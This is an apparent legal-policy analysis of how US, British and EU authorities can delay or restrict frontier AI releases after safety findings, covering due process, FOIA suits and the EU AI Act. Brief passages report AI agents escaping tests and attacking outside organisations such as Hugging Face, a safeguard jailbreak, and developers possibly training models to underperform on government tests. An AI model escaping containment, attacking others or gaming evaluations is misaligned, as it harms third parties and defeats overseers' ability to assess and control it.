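The government's need for secrecy is more serious. If officials disclosed the test questions, they might reveal which weaknesses in American networks worry them most. The developer could also train its model to do badly on those particular questions. Under the *Ralls* ruling, officials could withhold the questions, and a developer might receive very little if everything important was classified.

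Another appeals court required more in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The government had frozen an Oregon charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism. The court held that the Treasury should have given the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it, unless there was a good reason not to. It still upheld the designation because it thought these failures had not affected the outcome.

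For a 30-day hold, a court should probably require a more formal process than a phone call but a less formal one than a trial. Officials could tell the developer which version they tested, describe in general terms what it did, and explain why this justified a delay. Developer staff with security clearances could examine the details, and someone outside the testing team could consider the developer's reply. None of this would require officials to publish the test.

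### When the hearing can come afterwards

In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a mine immediately if it endangered the public, but only under specific standards. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

A flaw in a model that is already public can also be an emergency, since attackers can use it while discussions continue. But officials must show that waiting would cause harm. Lin rejected the Pentagon's claim of urgency because the department had used Claude under the disputed terms for more than a year and planned to take six months to remove it.

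The Constitution sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing. The closest comparison may be *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a harness-racing trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing because the test gave it good reason to suspect him. But the Court held that the law violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

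In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a procedure that could take 90 days to review a banker's suspension. A grand jury had already charged him with a crime, so a body independent of the regulator had found reason to act. Officials who restrict a model have no such independent finding unless outside experts check the evidence first. For a 30-day hold, a hearing in the fourth week would come too late to do much good. A decision within about a week would be easier to defend.

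### The procedure in June 2026

The public record of the June shutdown is incomplete, but it allows a rough comparison.

| Protection | What Anthropic reportedly received |
|---|---|
| Notice before the action | A call giving it 90 minutes to remove both models, then a letter that took effect at once |
| Reasons and evidence | Verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and a letter without specific details; Amazon had separately told Anthropic about the jailbreak |
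| A chance to answer beforehand | Calls on the day of the letter, when Amodei asked for more time and information |
| A prompt hearing afterwards | Technical talks within days, but no known formal hearing, independent decision-maker or deadline |

The government's best defence is that Fable was already public and officials believed they had proof of a dangerous flaw, which would probably allow them to restrict it before holding a hearing. They would have more trouble explaining why they did not give Anthropic the evidence soon afterwards. Amazon's report was apparently not classified, since Anthropic later showed it to an outside security expert. If due process applied, the *Ralls* ruling would entitle Anthropic to any unclassified report that officials relied on.

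The talks in Washington may have supplied some of what was missing. Anthropic evidently learned enough to build a new classifier, and officials considered its changes before they lifted the controls. But CFIUS had also met with Ralls, and the court found those meetings insufficient because Ralls did not know what it had to answer. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew this by mid-June, because neither side has published their conversations.

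Outside critics focused on the lack of a regular process. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that the department had acted on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria. It added that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a point Anthropic could have raised at a hearing. Rasser thought the lack of independent validation and of a public written record was a problem even if the government was right about the risk.

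A lawsuit would now face another obstacle, because the restriction ended after 18 days and courts do not normally decide disputes that are over. The D.C. Circuit allowed an exception in *Ralls*. The president had revoked the CFIUS order when he issued his own, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge it, because such orders end too quickly for a full lawsuit and Ralls could reasonably expect to face another. As a rule of thumb, the court treated government actions that typically last less than two years as too short to litigate fully. It left the merits of the challenge to the lower court. Anthropic could point out that the Commerce Department has expressly kept the option of requiring licences again, but would still have to persuade a judge that this was likely.

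## Secrecy, and who is able to challenge a delay

Anthropic received the June letter and so had the clearest right to challenge it, but never sued. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about a customer's lawsuit, the company pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. At the time, Anthropic was suing the same administration in two courts over the Pentagon's designation.

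Anthropic has not explained the difference, but it had little goodwill left to protect at the Pentagon, which had already cut it off. In June, it needed the Commerce Department to let it sell its two best models again, and it would soon have others to release. A court might have let it sell Fable 5 again but could not have stopped the department from sending another letter about the next model. OpenAI had even less reason to sue over a 13-day delay.

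Customers, competitors and campaign groups can sue more freely because they don't need the government's approval to release anything. But they have to show that officials harmed them, and often they can't find out what officials did.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it sued in federal court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that the company told the court it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously".

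Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It asked the judge to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

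The APA claim looked weak, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from ordinary review. The emergency powers act was more promising because it exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. Government lawyers themselves cited this exemption in *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The export-control statute carries over the same limit. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who made TikTok videos used the exemption to win a preliminary injunction against Commerce Department restrictions on the app.

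A customer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. Because Congress wrote this exemption into the statute, the argument comes closer than most to identifying the "clear and mandatory" prohibition that the D.C. Circuit requires. The government could reply that the exemption does not cover technology already under certain export controls. The court would then return to the question of whether a hosted model is controlled technology.

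A customer might also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. Removing two models for 18 days might not qualify, but a general power to decide who may use frontier AI worldwide probably would.

No judge considered any of this. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

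### Whether the case could have continued

If Legion had continued the case, the government would probably have argued that it was moot, because a judge could hardly order the department to lift controls it had already lifted. Legion could not have overcome that argument by seeking damages, because the statutes it relied on don't provide for them against the government.

However, officials cannot always avoid a ruling by stopping what they were doing, because the "voluntary cessation" exception requires the government to show that it is unlikely to do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued over his place on the No Fly List. The government removed him and declared that it would not relist him based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he repeated his past conduct.

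The Commerce Department gave even less assurance in June, since it expressly kept the option of requiring licences again. That would have been Legion's best argument that the dispute was not over, though courts do sometimes accept that one is. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms company's appeal against the State Department after finding no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions. It also vacated the lower court's opinion, so the case left no ruling on the merits.

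Government lawyers made a similar argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), after the State Department had stopped regulating exports of files for 3-D printed guns. A separate exception, for government actions too brief to litigate, helped the wind farm company Ralls. To use it, Legion would have had to show that it was itself likely to lose a model again.

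### Who has standing to sue over a delay

Legion's standing was fairly straightforward, because the June letter had plainly caused its loss and a court order lifting the controls would probably have restored its access.

Under *Murthy*, an OpenAI customer would have had more trouble tracing the GPT-5.6 delay to officials. Altman's post that OpenAI had planned open access for that day would have been good evidence. But the wait ended within two weeks, before most courts would have ruled.

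The Supreme Court has recently been receptive to challenges from businesses harmed by rules that apply to someone else. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's car-emission rules. The rules applied to carmakers, but fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower fuel sales. An AI developer's customers could make the same argument against a binding order. A request is harder to challenge because its effect depends on what the developer decides to do.

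Companies that officials left off a list of trusted partners may not know whom to blame. A rival might be using a model they can't get, but they cannot check who is on the list or why. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, describes the wider problem in the *Complaint* (2026) from its lawsuit: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

Others have standing in theory but probably won't use it. The June letter cut off UK AISI while it was testing the two models, but a British government body is very unlikely to sue an ally over an 18-day interruption.

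Members of the public generally cannot sue just because they think the government is breaking the law. But under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses, without showing that the records affect them personally.

### The framework nobody published

The most important of these records is the voluntary framework that EO 14409 called for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished it by their deadline at the start of August, but they did not release it. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

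People briefed on the framework nevertheless described some of its contents to Axios, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises their account. The framework covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define either standard clearly. During the 30-day review by officials from several parts of the administration, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use.

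If those accounts are right, the framework would require considerably more than early access, since developers use new models in their own research. It also excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

The White House discussed the framework with selected companies on August 4, while those not invited had to rely on news reports. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the text. It still had not done so when CBS News (2026) reported on the matter two days later.

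On August 7, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the two White House offices that had made the GPT-5.6 request, as well as to BIS and the Treasury. The group sought the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the process. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". No agency had produced a record by September 1, when the group sued.

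The group asked for the records by the end of September, arguing that several models might pass through the secret process before an ordinary case finished. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that California state senator Josh Becker supported the motion with a declaration. California's legislature was considering its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

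The first response came quickly, in mid-September, when the White House science office released 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus found little in them beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but on October 30 the government refused to release the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

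### What the government withheld

The government accompanied its refusal with a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said it could not release any part of them.

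| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security (1), secrecy under another statute (3), privilege (5) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Privilege (5) |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter to AI developers, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security (1), secrecy under another statute (3), confidential business information (4) |

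The index describes emails and a letter that identify trusted partners that had been cleared for early access to a covered model. This is the best documentary sign so far that officials approved recipients by name, which OpenAI's public account left unclear. The first of these records dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, and the last shows that the practice continued after the framework was complete. The index's descriptions do not show which developers were involved or whether officials ever turned a customer down.

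The government also cited the draft executive order as the record covering its legal authority. That is odd, because a draft order cannot authorise anything. The draft may contain legal advice about agencies' powers, or there may be no separate document setting out the authority for the framework.

By early November no court ruling on these claims had appeared. A judge reviews an agency's refusal afresh, and the agency must justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. The national security claim is valid only if an authorised official has classified the information and can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025).

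That is awkward for the government, since the official who spoke in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the text later. The presidential order on classification allows officials to classify a document even after a FOIA request for it arrives, but under stricter procedures. If the government can show that it followed them, judges usually defer to its predictions of harm from disclosure.

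Its other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects certain information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act seems unlikely to cover a whole set of procedures that officials wrote and shared with companies. The privilege for internal deliberations protects advice given before a decision, but this document appears to be final.

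Presidential communications have broader protection, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), a judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about a framework that officials showed to companies.

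The government has a better case for hiding customers' names, because it says they come from confidential lists that developers submitted. Even then, a judge could ask why it cannot black out the names and release the rest.

### The bank regulator's pause letters

An earlier FOIA lawsuit shows what such private requests can look like. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, asked some of them to "pause all crypto asset-related activity", though it had no rule against that business. The agency's inspector general revealed the practice in October 2023 and criticised the FDIC for not setting a timetable for its reviews or explaining what would end them.

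History Associates, a research firm hired by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued for the letters in June 2024. The FDIC released about two dozen, but it had blacked out so much that Judge Ana Reyes ordered it to try again. In February 2025, after a change of administration, the agency's acting chairman, Travis Hill, published 175 documents about its supervision of banks' crypto business. Hill, who had criticised the earlier policy, said banks had met with repeated questions, months of silence and instructions to pause or not expand.

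The letters were polite, and many of their questions were reasonable for a bank supervisor to ask, especially after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. They show how a regulator can hold up a lawful business by asking for a pause and never saying when it will end, though they do not prove that officials planned to drive crypto companies out of banking. A bank that received a letter could not easily tell whether other banks had received the same request. Evidence that they had would have helped it argue that the FDIC was applying an unpublished rule.

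The comparison also shows the limits of FOIA. The earliest letters date from March 2022, so the public waited more than two and a half years to read them, and the fullest release came from an official who disliked the policy. An AI developer will usually have replaced a model several times in that period. Records can still help in a later lawsuit or help persuade Congress to change the law, but they are unlikely to shorten a 30-day delay. FOIA covers only records that exist, so if officials phone a developer, there may be nothing to release.

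### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of this process secret. Publishing the cyber threshold, like disclosing the test questions, could expose weak points in American networks and help developers game the tests. Publishing an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards would be more dangerous, because it could give attackers working instructions.

Publishing a list of trusted partners could expose them to attack. A small utility with early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to steal that access. Developers may also share less with the government if they expect competitors to read their customer lists.

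These reasons apply to particular facts, most of which become less sensitive with time. The reasons don't explain why officials must hide who makes the decision or how long it can take. Protect Democracy says it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy about the terms and criteria was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and could lead to avoidable mistakes.

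The government has published rules for a secret cyber process before. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they discovered or keep it for spying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted description of the process through a FOIA lawsuit in 2015. Two years later the White House published a charter that named the participating agencies and listed what they must consider, without revealing the flaws themselves.

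A similar document for frontier models could leave out the threshold, the test questions and any unrepaired weakness, and still include:

- which official decides, and under what legal authority
- how long each stage can last, and who can extend it
- how officials choose trusted partners, and how a company can apply
- how many models officials reviewed in the past year, and how often they asked for a delay
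- what happens to a developer that declines to take part

Officials could also publish more about a model once the danger has passed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation organisation, published their own analysis the same day. This suggests that a few weeks can be enough to write a useful public account of even a serious security failure, although OpenAI controlled what the evaluators could see, and describing a past attack is safer than describing one that would still work.

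Explaining what happens to a developer that declines would probably be the hardest of these for officials to accept. If they threatened an export licence requirement in writing, a developer could challenge the policy, as employers challenged OSHA's. But more developers might refuse if officials promised that refusing would have no consequences.

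## How Britain and the European Union treat such findings

British evaluators have no more legal power over a model's release than CAISI does, but the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. In deciding whether someone can challenge advice in court, English judges do not apply the American finality test, while EU judges apply a similar rule that is in some ways stricter.

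### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the British government's technology department, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties. It cannot demand access to a model, block a launch or fine a developer that ignores its advice. The leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. It publishes many of its results, including some on American models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

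In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got access, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, the policy did not stop UK AISI from helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June.

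Anthropic seems to have gone along with the request. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had offered only to a group of American organisations. On September 22, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. UK AISI could still test a model as an ordinary customer once it was public, but any warning would come too late to affect the launch.

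The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, UK AISI had no legal claim against either company. Its access depended on the goodwill of the developers, who had more to lose by displeasing the US government than the British one.

A British law could give the institute a firmer right of access, but none exists. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but by early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. Even a strong law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before they offer it in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there.

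### When English courts review advice

In England a person can ask for judicial review of a decision or action "in relation to the exercise of a public function". The rule does not require the action to have legal consequences, so a developer could in principle challenge a UK AISI report or an official's request, though judges rarely interfere with advice.

The leading case is *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Health department guidance had told doctors they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She lost 3–2 in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

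Lord Bridge explained that courts do not normally review whether non-statutory advice is reasonable, but they can correct a mistake of law in advice that a government department publishes. The UK Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021). It held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct, but that a policy does not have to explain the law fully.

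A developer that thinks UK AISI scored a test wrongly would gain little from the *Gillick* exception, because a measurement of hacking skill contains no statement of law. It would be more useful if officials wrongly announced that the law required a developer to delay a release.

A complaint about unfair procedure might do better. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), government inspectors were investigating a publishing company run by Robert Maxwell. They could only report what they found, but the Court of Appeal held that they had to act fairly because their report could ruin reputations and careers. Before criticising anyone, they had to tell that person the substance of the criticism and allow a reply. Maxwell and his fellow directors could not insist on reading the witnesses' evidence first.

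The English rule is more generous than the US Supreme Court's rule that reputational harm alone does not trigger due process. It is uncertain how far the English rule would apply to UK AISI, because the inspectors were using statutory powers to investigate possible misconduct, while UK AISI tests a product with its maker's consent. Showing the developer a draft and considering its corrections would probably satisfy the rule.

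### Non-binding acts in EU law

EU judges first look at an act's legal effect. The treaty that governs their powers lets them annul binding acts of EU institutions but expressly excludes recommendations and opinions. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium challenged a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online, arguing that the Commission was regulating gambling without the power to do so.

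The Court of Justice rejected the case without deciding that question. It reasoned that the treaty gives institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is separate from their power to bind. Judges will disregard the label if an act's content shows that the institution meant it to bind, but this recommendation was mostly worded in optional terms and stated that it imposed no obligations. Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the court, had proposed a broader test because recommendations can change people's behaviour without binding them.

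A non-binding act can also reach the EU's judges through a national court, as in *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19, 2021). The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor retail products, and the French bank regulator announced that it would follow them. A federation of French banks challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court of Justice held that the banks could not have sought annulment directly, but that a national court could refer the question. It upheld the guidelines.

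The banks could use this route because a national regulator had acted on the guidelines. An AI developer may have no national decision to challenge, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If the Commission published a damaging evaluation and did nothing else, the developer would have to wait for a national body to rely on it, perhaps by telling hospitals not to buy the model. The developer could also seek compensation from the EU, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

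### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Commission rarely needs to rely on a finding alone, however, because the AI Act gives it binding powers. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers under a procedure set partly by the Act and partly by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

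| Power | What the Commission can do | What the developer is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | A decision stating what access it must give and by when, and a chance to object to the experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, better safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Exact grounds and normally at least 10 working days to respond |
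| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin | Probably the same rights, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, and access to the evidence |

According to the summary on its website, the European Commission can ask for source code under *Article 92* when it evaluates a model. The Commission's procedural rules also list the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. UK AISI has to negotiate for any of this.

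The European Commission's published text of Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply, which makes the request much closer to an order than the one OpenAI received in June. The AI Office can first start a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make promises from that dialogue binding. These promises resemble the commitments Anthropic made in June to get its models back on sale, but they have a basis in statute.

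The Commission can request better safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, even though those steps are more drastic. Both kinds of measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and EU judges would expect a withdrawal to be proportionate to the danger.

#### Hearings and access to evidence

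The right to a hearing before a measure takes effect comes from Article 94 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 94*. It extends to AI developers the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers unsafe or non-compliant products. Officials must state their exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The June letter to Anthropic came with no such guarantee.

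A developer facing a fine gets access to the file only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings. It can then see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they agree not to share it with the company. The procedural rules give no similar right to a developer that only has to withdraw its model.

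#### The limits of an emergency ban

The Commission can impose an interim measure only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous model would therefore not qualify if its developer had complied with the Act.

A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission wrote its procedural rules under provisions such as *Article 101*, which lets it adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". The developer could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is too important to create through procedural rules. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the interim rule only lets it act sooner.

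#### Review by EU judges

A developer can ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul a binding measure. A lawsuit does not suspend the measure automatically, so the developer would also have to persuade a judge to pause it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on its own view of the right penalty, instead of only checking the Commission's reasoning. An appeal therefore carries some risk of a larger fine.

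### What the Commission has used so far

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the detailed procedures followed on August 10 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not face full enforcement until August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). This delay does not cover the newest models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

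On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

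In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. It later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public report of a compulsory evaluation, an interim ban, a withdrawal or a fine against the developer of a general-purpose model.

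The incidents could also test how early the Commission can act. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubted that the Act reached that far. If the experts are right, the Commission may struggle to act on a dangerous test result while a developer is still experimenting. The interim rule suggests that the Commission expects to be able to stop a finished model just before release.

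In July 2026, legislators added separate powers over products that developers build on their own models, a category that seems to include ChatGPT. These powers allow inspections, binding commitments and fines. The Commission was still consulting in October on procedures for using them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

### Speed and accountability

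Suppose evaluators discover two weeks before a launch that a model can take over water companies' control systems. UK AISI could phone the developer that afternoon to explain the flaw, and the developer could agree to wait without anyone having to prove a breach of any law. If the developer refused, the institute could publish a warning but could not stop the launch.

The Commission could stop the launch in the EU, but under its ordinary procedure the 10 working days it must give the developer would take up the whole two weeks. It would probably have to use an interim measure instead, which would first require evidence of a breach. By comparison, the US Commerce Department imposed its June licence requirement within about a day of Amazon's warning.

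Staffing may slow the Commission more than the hearing rules do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

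The EU process is slower, but it gives the developer reasons for a decision and the right to challenge it in court. The developer's customers have weaker rights, because they can usually challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Customers and campaign groups can bring a case more easily in the English courts, where they need only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, though UK AISI makes few decisions worth challenging.

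The Commission's formal powers can also strengthen its informal pressure. A developer that receives a question from the AI Office about a safety concern knows that it could lead to a fine or the model's withdrawal, whereas a question from UK AISI could not. If the developer withdraws the model during the structured dialogue, before the Commission adopts a decision, EU judges will have nothing to annul.

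## Legal forms available without a new statute

An American president could make the handling of safety findings more regular without waiting for Congress. An executive order can't create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and Just Security pointed out that EO 14409 doesn't invoke one. But officials can already publish findings, make requests, issue guidance, settle legal questions and restrict exports. Each of these could replace some of the calls and private letters of June 2026, though each leaves some room for coercion. The times in the table are rough estimates.

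| Form | Who could use it | Time needed | Could a court review it? | How officials could still coerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report with the developer's reply | CAISI | A few weeks after testing | Almost certainly not | Threaten to publish at a damaging moment |
| Written, logged release request | Any official | Hours | Probably not under the APA, but it could support a constitutional claim | Send a polite letter and make the threat by phone |
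| Guidance with public comment | An agency with duties in the area | Several months | Mainly if officials treat it as binding | Offer faster treatment to companies that follow it |
| Declaratory order | An agency applying a law it administers, but not export controls | Months | Yes | Delay the answer or hint that it will be unfavourable |
| Published export classification | Commerce, with Defense and State | Weeks | Only for a plain breach of the statute or the Constitution | Describe the item so that only one model fits |

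### A published report with the developer's reply

CAISI already publishes assessments of Chinese models, so it needs no new power to do the same for American ones. The Federal Register text of EO 14409 also provides for officials to share cyber assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The main obstacle is the White House, which told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

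A useful report would state which version was tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and time evaluators gave it, and how uncertain the result is. For example, if a model breaks into a test network in six of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A developer told only that its model "succeeds 60% of the time" would not know which range applies.

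CAISI could send the developer a draft of its findings, allow a week for a reply, and publish the findings and the reply together, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should also state that it has no power to approve or stop a release. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007), which set standards for guidance across the executive branch, does not treat a plain summary of a research project's method and conclusions as guidance. But if CAISI added that nobody should release a model above a certain score, it would be setting policy.

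The bulletin recognises that an agency's statement that a product is unsafe may have large economic effects even if it binds no one. An official could exploit this by offering to withhold an unfavourable report if the developer delays its launch. CAISI could prevent that by fixing the publication date in advance and keeping to it whether or not the developer delays.

### A written and logged request

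Officials need no special authority to ask a developer to delay a model's release, but they could put each request in writing, with the name of the responsible official, the reason, an end date and a statement that refusing carries no penalty. They could also record each request in a log that an inspector general can read immediately and the public can read after the model is released.

The end date may be the most important part of a government model review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed that a review should end in release by default, and that officials who wanted more time should have to invoke a legal power and explain why. OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 at any time, but it waited for a "green light". If the end date were in writing, a developer could launch that day without further word from the government.

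De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also wants reviews to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay to gather more evidence
- a restriction under a named legal power

Officials would give written reasons for each decision, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The administration could add these procedures to its voluntary framework now. But unless the administration changed the order's disclaimer of enforceable rights, a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the procedures.

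A developer that wanted a court to review the request could still use the log to show that others had received the same demand under a settled policy.

### Guidance with public comment

Guidance is better suited to questions that affect every developer, such as which kinds of test results will lead officials to ask for a delay. Under the 2007 bulletin, a senior official approves significant guidance and the agency posts it online. The agency avoids words such as "must" unless describing an existing legal duty, and it lets the public ask for changes. If the guidance could affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, the agency normally publishes a draft and responds to comments. At the hypothetical cost of $10 million a day used earlier, a ten-day delay would reach that amount.

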